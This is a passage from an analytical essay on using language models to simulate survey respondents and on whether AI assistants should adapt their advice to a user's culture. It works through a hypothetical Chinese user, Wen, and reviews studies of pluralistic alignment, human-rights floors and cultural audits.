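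Better accuracy would remove part of this objection. Suchecki and Florès found that profiles accounted for two to three times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Anyone who relied on those answers would greatly overestimate how much background determines opinion, and an accurate model would avoid that error. The rest of the objection applies equally to a published table of opinion by race. Whether such a table essentialises depends largely on whether it presents the differences as averages or as what Black people think.

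### Supplementing people, and sparing them

Few defenders of silicon samples want to stop interviewing people altogether. Lin accepts models as simulators that supplement human data. Suchecki and Florès, one of whom works for a research company, think their results support using models to explore the likely direction of an effect, test questionnaires and compare broad segments of a population. They reject using models to create simulated copies of individuals or to make comparisons within a segment.

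In a pilot study, a wrong simulated answer wastes some time, but the human survey that follows can correct it. Lin sees a dilemma for a researcher who skips that survey, because checking whether simulated answers apply to people means collecting people's answers, which removes much of the saving. The researcher could validate the model once and reuse it on similar questions, but opinions change after training ends, and the model's agreement with people on one subject is a poor guide to its agreement on another.

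A researcher who tries many ways of setting up a model and reports the one that best matches human data hasn't shown that it will match new data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines how the match depends on which model is used, its randomness or reasoning setting, how much demographic detail it is given and how the answer scale is presented.

The strongest case for substitution may be research that would harm the participants. One proposal reviewed by Agnew and colleagues was to use models to test what to say to a suicidal person. Agnew and colleagues concede that practical faults in the models don't defeat this argument, since a researcher might accept less accurate answers to keep people safe. But if a question is too dangerous to put to people, the model's answer is also hard to check, and a mistake here could lead to a death. Simulated patients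 might help crisis workers practise, but researchers shouldn't use them to decide what crisis workers say, particularly when people who have survived such a crisis may be willing to advise.

The case for using a model in place of people is better when the task itself causes the distress, as with rating thousands of violent posts. A model can do most of the rating while a few volunteers who know what they will see check a sample.

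### Four reasons for giving a model an identity

Wang and colleagues sort the uses of identity prompts by why the identity is there:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Contingent: the answer depends on being a member | What is it like to be a woman in the United States? |
| Relevant: members may tend to answer differently | What do you think about immigration? |
| Subjective: the task is a judgment that identity may affect | Is this message offensive? |
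| Coverage: the researcher wants a wide range of answers | What do you think about chatbots in therapy? |

All the objections apply to contingent questions. The models misportrayed several groups, flattened all of them, and had no experience to report. Even a plausible paragraph about living with impaired vision wouldn't be testimony, and presenting it as testimony would replace someone who could give it. The only defensible use seems to be rehearsal, such as trying out an interview guide before meeting real participants.

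When identity is relevant to a question, whether to use a model depends more on what the researcher will use the answers for. The evidence that models misportray groups and lose the variety within them is a strong reason not to publish simulated figures for what non-binary people think or how much they disagree. It is a much weaker reason not to use a model to find confusing questions in a draft poll. Wang and colleagues also count surveys of workplace harassment among the questions where identity is relevant, but these need real respondents for a simpler reason. A model has no information about what happened in a particular person's office.

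Wang and colleagues consider subjective tasks less risky, partly because they found no misportrayal there, and would let models do some labelling that is too expensive for people to do. But their tests involved only a few messages, and Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling models to answer as Black raters made the models' judgments of offensiveness less like those of Black raters. Models may be acceptable for labelling obviously abusive messages, but a dataset presented as a record of how Black readers judge borderline messages should come from Black readers, since their disagreements are part of that record.

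When the aim is to cover a wide range of responses, the simulated person doesn't have to represent a group, so the objections about accuracy and speaking for others mostly don't apply. Essentialising is still a risk, but it is easy to avoid. Wang and colleagues compared demographic labels with political leanings, personality types, star signs and random descriptions, such as having a cat called George. In every model, some description without a sensitive label produced at least as wide a range of answers as the demographic labels did. A designer who wants unexpected reactions to a therapy chatbot therefore has little reason to ask a model to respond as a Black woman. If she wants to know what Black women in particular would notice, she should ask Black women.

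## Whether an assistant should adopt the values of its user's culture

In 2018 the World Values Survey interviewed 3,036 people in China, and only 29 disagreed that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Suppose one of the 29, a woman called Wen, asks a chatbot whether to leave her job in Chengdu and look after her father, and adds that she thinks parents should arrange their own care. If the chatbot replied that she has a duty to go home, about 98 per cent of the people interviewed would agree, but their agreement wouldn't make it good advice for Wen.

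### From a survey majority to one person's decision

Someone who wants assistants to match local values might argue like this:

1. Most people in China think that adult children have a duty to care for their parents.
2. Wen lives in China.
3. Therefore an assistant should tell Wen that she has this duty.

The third statement doesn't follow from the first two, because it is about what an assistant should do, while they are about what people think and where Wen lives. The missing premise is that an assistant should advise people in line with the majority view in their country. Evaluators rarely state this premise, but they rely on it whenever they treat the distance between a model's advice and a national average as an error.

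One statistical defence of the premise is that if a chatbot knows only a user's country, the majority view there is the best guess at her own. The guess would be more likely to be right in China than in South Korea, where opinion is divided, but in either country it stops being useful once the user says what she thinks, as Wen has done.

A bolder defence is that a community has authority over how its members live. A survey can't establish this authority, and few people would accept it in every case. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, report that 91 per cent of New Zealanders told the World Values Survey that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 per cent of people in Tajikistan. If the majority view settled what to advise, an assistant should tell a Tajik woman that her husband's violence may be justified. In *Artificial Intelligence,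 Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that people have preferences about how others behave, and that a system that counts those preferences automatically can restrict other people's freedom. When people agree that adult children owe their parents care, they are partly expressing a preference of this kind.

A better, more modest defence is that Wen may want to consider how people around her would react, for example if her relatives would stop speaking to her or her neighbours would gossip. But then the majority view matters as a fact about her situation, and the assistant can mention it without endorsing it.

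Arguments for leaving a model's default values alone have the same gap. A chatbot that tells everyone to put their own career first is also taking a side, and Wen has no reason to agree with it just because many Americans would.

### Four positions on adaptation

The case for adapting to the user's culture starts from evidence that default values are not neutral. Jeripity Venkata, who audited assistants' personal advice and found it individualist by default, worries that their worldwide use will push people in collectivist societies away from their own traditions. Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, argues in the essay *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that ideas of the good life are too diverse for one universal model. He quotes Arthur Mensch, a founder of the French company Mistral, who sees American models as a threat to other cultures and says French and American values differ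 "in subtle but important ways".

A second position is that assistants may adapt as long as they meet a common minimum standard, such as human rights. Zhou and colleagues favour this, and Gabriel treats human rights as one promising basis for the standard. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a test for models. It sorts issues into those with a recognised legal, scientific or ethical standard ("consensus") and those without one ("pluralism"). Answers on consensus issues must follow the standard, while answers on pluralism issues must respect local laws and sensitivities, include the main viewpoints and avoid pushing one of them.

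Others want the assistant to set out the range of reasonable views and let the user choose. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define this as one of three forms of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*.

Finally, an assistant could respond to what a user says without assuming anything from her group membership. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *CCBENCH*. They want models to infer which customs a user follows from what she has said, since members of a culture differ in how far they follow its norms. A chatbot taking this approach would not guess Min-ji's sense of duty from her name.

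These positions differ on Wen's question. Adapting to her culture would give her the answer she has already rejected. A human rights floor would probably leave the matter open, since neither choice obviously violates anyone's rights. Chen and colleagues' system could go either way, because they also label each issue as global or regional. People disagree worldwide about care for parents, but an annotator who labelled the issue regional could reasonably find a consensus in China. An answer that supported Wen might then fail for departing from the accepted standard.

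Responding to the individual serves Wen best, but people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less, a problem Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. For example, a woman might tell a chatbot that she doesn't mind giving up her career, because wives in her family always do. If the chatbot simply helps her resign, it may be acting on a preference that her circumstances forced on her, but arguing with her would mean assuming that she doesn't know her own mind. A reasonable compromise is to mention the alternatives once and then help with what she decides.

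An assistant could also combine these positions, depending on what the user has revealed. It could follow Wen's stated view, offer a range of views to someone who has stated none, and refuse to justify violence to either of them. The majority view would then have a small role, mainly as information about how other people are likely to react.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define pluralism precisely enough for researchers to measure it. Let x be a question, y an answer and M the model:

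| Form | Definition | What a user in South Korea might get |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | M(x) contains every reasonable answer to x | The case for moving home, the case for staying, and the options in between |
| Steerable | M(x, a) faithfully reflects a chosen attribute a, such as a value or a culture | Confucian advice if she asks for it, feminist advice if she asks for that |
| Distributional | M gives each answer y as often as a population G does | "You have a duty" about 58 times in 100, and "you don't" about 10 times |

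Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the full range of reasonable answers, is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They recommend this approach for advice because current models often give advice confidently but inconsistently. The main danger is false balance, which a model could reduce by saying how much support each view has. The answers also have to be long, and they could be tiresome for someone who wants a recommendation.

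Steerable pluralism suits customisation, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* places both cultural alignment and personalisation under it. The two can conflict. For example, a model steered by the attribute "Chinese" should tell Wen to go home, but a model steered by Wen's own stated values should not. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes risk stereotyping, and that someone has to decide which attributes a model should refuse to reflect.

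Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating survey respondents, but it makes little sense for advice, since two women with the same problem would get opposite answers by chance. An assistant that followed it would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard alignment training reduces this pluralism, which matters much more for polling than for advising Wen.

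All three definitions leave open whose judgments count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this a separate choice, between the whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. The choice can determine whether a model presents Wen's view. Suppose an Overton model includes any view that at least 5 per cent of people hold. If the population is China, the model would leave out her view, because fewer than 1 per cent of people there disagreed about the duty to parents. If the view only has to reach 5 per cent in at least one country, the model would include it, because only about one adult in five in Finland accepts such a duty. A model that presents only the range of opinion within a user's country can therefore exclude dissenters almost as effectively as one that gives the majority answer.

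Few methods for producing such answers existed when Sorensen and colleagues wrote. An early one, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with several community-specific models and needed another model to merge their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes training a single small model to cover several perspectives. This takes less compute but doesn't determine which perspectives are reasonable.

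### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles that people could accept as fair while continuing to disagree about much else. Even someone who had found the correct moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. A powerful technology built on one moral doctrine would impose it on people who reject it.

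Gabriel finds it appealing for AI to follow the principles of justice that each society already endorses, so that nobody has foreign values imposed on them, but he gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some practices are oppressive even if most people in a society support them. Decent societies with different ideas of what is right still come into conflict, so they need some shared principles. And AI, like the internet, may be too global for each country to have its own version.

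Gabriel then considers three ways to find broader principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. A Confucian, a Muslim and a secular liberal might all oppose torture without agreeing on why it is wrong. Human rights are the leading example. Rights against interference, such as freedom from violence, have wide support but give little guidance on everyday questions. Rights to goods such as health care would give a system more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't clear what they require of a chatbot.

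The second is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. People choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society, so they have no reason to favour themselves. Gabriel suggests they would want safety, some human control, and benefits for the worst off. The same method can apply to cultural adaptation. Someone who did not know whether she was a typical member of her society or a dissenter like Wen would probably reject an assistant that always sided with the majority. She might accept one that started from local custom, as long as it changed course when she told it to.

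The third is to combine people's views, through a formula or through voting and discussion. Formulas are limited by results such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy all of a few mild-looking conditions. Voting has a different problem, because even a fair vote in China on the duty to parents would go against Wen. Gabriel's argument supports giving people a say over the principles an assistant follows, which is different from letting them vote on each other's lives.

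### Do less Western models endorse more rights violations?

Zhou and colleagues looked for a conflict between cultural inclusion and human rights. They gave World Values Survey questions to five models and compared their answers with those of people in each country. Three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then classified each answer by whether it violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models classified it as one.

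In the table, the second column shows how strongly each model's resemblance to a country went with that country being Western. The other columns give the share of answers judged to violate at least one article:

| Model | Link with Western countries | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
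| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights. This is roughly the gap, in percentage points, between those models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5, which they rate as the most WEIRD of the five models, had almost the same rate as Qwen, and BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. These results are better evidence that GPT-4 did well than that Western values protect rights. GPT-4 also differed from BLOOM in many ways besides culture, and all five models are now old.

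The judging adds further doubt, because all three judges were also among the models being tested. Their verdicts matched the final human labels in 91 per cent of a sample of 150 answers, so their error rate was larger than the differences between most of the models. Most of the errors were on answers that the human annotators had also disagreed about, often concerning gender equality and discrimination, which are central to the claim.

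Some of the answers counted as violations don't endorse a violation. One question asked how often the authorities prevent opposition candidates from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although it only reports that a violation happens. Other answers are more troubling, such as BLOOM's agreement that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, but GPT-3.5 agreed with that statement too.

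The conflict that worries Zhou and colleagues is nevertheless real for some questions, as the survey figures alone show. An assistant that faithfully matched opinion in Tajikistan on wife-beating would contradict any serious account of women's rights. This is a reason to set a minimum standard that applies in every culture, but it doesn't show that adapting to a user's culture on other subjects, such as how to address an uncle or whom to consult before an operation, makes a model less respectful of rights.

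### Is the floor itself Western?

Human rights have a less purely Western history than critics may claim when they argue that a floor built on them only moves the bias. The drafters of the Universal Declaration included Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, and African, Asian and Latin American states were among the 58 members of the United Nations in 1948. Gabriel cites work that finds justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. However, most of Africa was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote.

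Regional charters answer part of that objection, because governments in Africa, the Arab world and South-East Asia wrote their own. Zhou and colleagues note that the charters share a commitment to dignity and equality but differ in emphasis. The African Charter, for example, gives more weight to collective rights and lists duties, including a duty to support one's parents if they are in need. An assistant that used the African Charter as its floor could not treat Wen's question as purely a matter of choice, while one that used the Universal Declaration could. Regional charters make the floor more legitimate but less widely shared. And because governments wrote them, they don't necessarily reflect what dissenters in those regions would accept.

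A model may not apply even a single minimum standard equally in every language. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right and translated them into seven other languages. Eleven models responded to the scenarios in free text, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the measure) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

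Most models endorsed the measures more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 was the extreme case, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. All the models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more than limits on civil and political rights, such as a fair trial. They also endorsed limits more during natural disasters than during civil unrest.

Endorsing a restriction isn't always a mistake, since a government may have good reason to close roads after an earthquake. Samway and colleagues compared the models with four human annotators on 20 of the scenarios. In free text, nine of the eleven models differed significantly from the humans, and most of those nine endorsed more restrictions than the humans did. Four people are too few to set a standard. The differences between languages are more informative, because the same measure in the same emergency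 doesn't become more acceptable when someone describes it in Hindi. Machine translation may explain some of the difference, though translations back into English stayed close in meaning to the originals.

Samway and colleagues also told the models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no instruction and almost 5 as a defender of authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4 in that role. The results show a tension between steerable pluralism and a common floor. Gemma gave the more faithful portrayal, which a novelist or debating coach might want, while Claude's position stayed the same regardless of the user. A developer can't maximise both, and has to decide on which topics a model should stop adapting to the user.

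### What assistants do with a stated country

The audit by Jeripity Venkata is the most direct evidence of how assistants advise people from different countries. Overall, the models' advice was more individualist than local values, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85). For Japan it was negative (−0.43), so the advice seemed more collectivist than the Japanese are.

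These gaps are unreliable because of the survey questions behind them. Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to a numbered question, but four of the five numbers belong to different questions in the World Values Survey questionnaire:

| Dilemmas | Subject according to the audit | Subject of that question in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a career, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | Deference to authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
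| A wife's career | Gender roles (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives |
| Therapy, a religious event | Religion (Q6) | Importance of religion |

The error seems to go beyond the labels. On the question labelled as deference to authority, China has the most collectivist score possible and Mexico the most individualist. That would be odd for deference to authority, but it fits confidence in government, which Chinese respondents report at very high levels. The audit also gives two different survey scores for India on the question about the wife's career, 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in a table. The gaps can't show how far the advice is from local values until someone recalculates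 them with the right questions, and the Japanese result is no more reliable than the others.

Even correct survey scores would not show that an assistant should match them. In the dilemma about a wife's career, a woman writes that her husband and both families expect her to leave her job, and that she does not want to. In Jeripity Venkata's example, advice to a user in India scores 3.9 and the survey score is 2.08, a "misalignment" of 1.82. To reduce this to zero, the assistant would have to lean towards the family's side and against what she has said she wants. In another dilemma, someone has had severe anxiety for almost a year and a doctor has recommended therapy, but the family fears the shame. In a religious country, advice to see the therapist could count as a cultural error. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit doesn't measure what users in each country want.

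The change in advice when a user states her country doesn't depend on the survey. With English prompts, the advice averaged 4.23 when the user gave no country, 3.05 for users who said they were from India, 3.50 for those from China, Japan or Mexico, and 4.40 for those from Germany. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that assistants already adapt to at least some countries.

Most of the ten users say what they want, and their wishes are the same whether or not they add "I am from India". If adding that sentence moves the advice towards family duty, the assistant may be giving a presumed culture more weight than a stated preference. Or it may be making sensible practical changes, such as suggesting an aunt who could mediate. A single score for collectivism can't distinguish the two, so someone would have to read the replies to judge whether the assistant adapted well.

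### What assistants do with customs a user reveals

Varadarajan and colleagues built their test around the differences among members of a culture. They started from health profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese) and extracted norms, such as deferring to elders, together with the values behind them. They then invented ten people per culture and decided at random whether each one held each value (+1) or not (−1). A person's attitude to a norm depends on

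average = sum of the person's scores on the values behind the norm / number of those values

A person follows the norm if the average is positive, avoids it if the average is negative, and is neutral if it is zero. Suppose the norm is a reluctance to question doctors, and politeness and respect for hierarchy both lie behind it. Someone who holds both values will follow the norm, someone who holds neither will avoid it, and someone who holds only one will be neutral.

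Each invented person had 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot, which revealed her habits without naming her culture. She then asked 52 health questions taken from real forums. For each question, GPT-5.2 drew up a checklist of what a reply should do to suit her, and later marked the models' replies against it. The table shows the percentage of suitable replies for norms that people followed and norms that they avoided:

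| Model and type of norm | No earlier conversation | After the conversations | Told the person's norms outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, norms the person follows | 3.5% | 6.5% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2, norms the person avoids | 47.3% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms the person follows | 2.1% | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms the person avoids | 38.2% | 45.3% | 39.4% |

GPT-5.2 scored nearly as well in the middle column when it had no information about the user, so its score there doesn't show that it is good at detecting when someone rejects a custom. A reply that never mentions elders suits a person who doesn't want to consult them, so dissenters like Wen mostly benefit from the model's default replies. People who follow their culture's customs get little accommodation, even after 18 conversations that reveal those customs. The complaint that assistants impose Western habits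 has much better support here than in the comparison with survey averages, because the invented users have shown what they prefer.

The low scores may overstate the failure. When a user asks about a rash, a good doctor might not mention her family, and would lose marks on a checklist that includes it. A responsible assistant should also accommodate some norms, such as distrust of doctors, only in its tone. GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and the checklists and marked the replies, including its own. Its marks agreed with those of two human annotators 64 and 62 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time. These problems are too small to explain the jump in scores when a model is given the norms outright. The jump suggests that a user who wants her customs respected should say so plainly, though even then the assistant will often fail to respect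 them.

### Who may settle the matter

Companies currently decide most of this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave, and refers to AI that more people can "help shape". An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, commits the company to customisability and intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm. OpenAI revised the version announced there partly in response to outside feedback. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, this approach is steerable pluralism, within limits that OpenAI sets. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and none of the main changes listed concerns culture.

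Anthropic trains Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles to guide training. Jeripity Venkata suggests that principles of individual autonomy in this training help to explain Claude's individualist advice. That is doubtful, because GPT-5.4, from a different company, gave advice that was almost exactly as individualist. Zhou and colleagues see the method as a way to build human rights into models, and cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on principles that about a thousand Americans had helped to write. This gave the public a more direct role than commenting on a company's draft does. But for a user in Lagos or Chengdu, principles written by the American public may be no more representative than those written by a company's staff.

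Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov go further in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), arguing that neither crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, nor constitutions can justify a controversial moral answer to people who reasonably disagree with it. In a later article with Geoff Keeling and a talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel proposes that the right principles are those that come out of a fair process and that developers can justify to the people AI systems affect. By that standard, feedback forms and national panels are at best a beginning, since billions of the people affected have no part in them.

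Governments have a better claim to speak for a population, but not always a good one. Gardels quotes China's internet regulator, which said in 2023 that AI-generated content "should embody core socialist values" and must not undermine national unity. He also reports the Chinese entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee's remark that every cultural zone will censor something. But a regulator's rule is not evidence of what a culture values, especially where citizens can't vote the government out or criticise it freely. A company that obeys such a rule and calls the result cultural alignment is mistaking the government's demands for the population's values.

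Wen has the strongest claim to decide, because she would be the one to give up her job. Her father has a claim too, since he needs care. An assistant can take his interests seriously without assuming that Wen shares the majority's view of her duty. It could ask what he needs, what he can afford and whether her brother could help.
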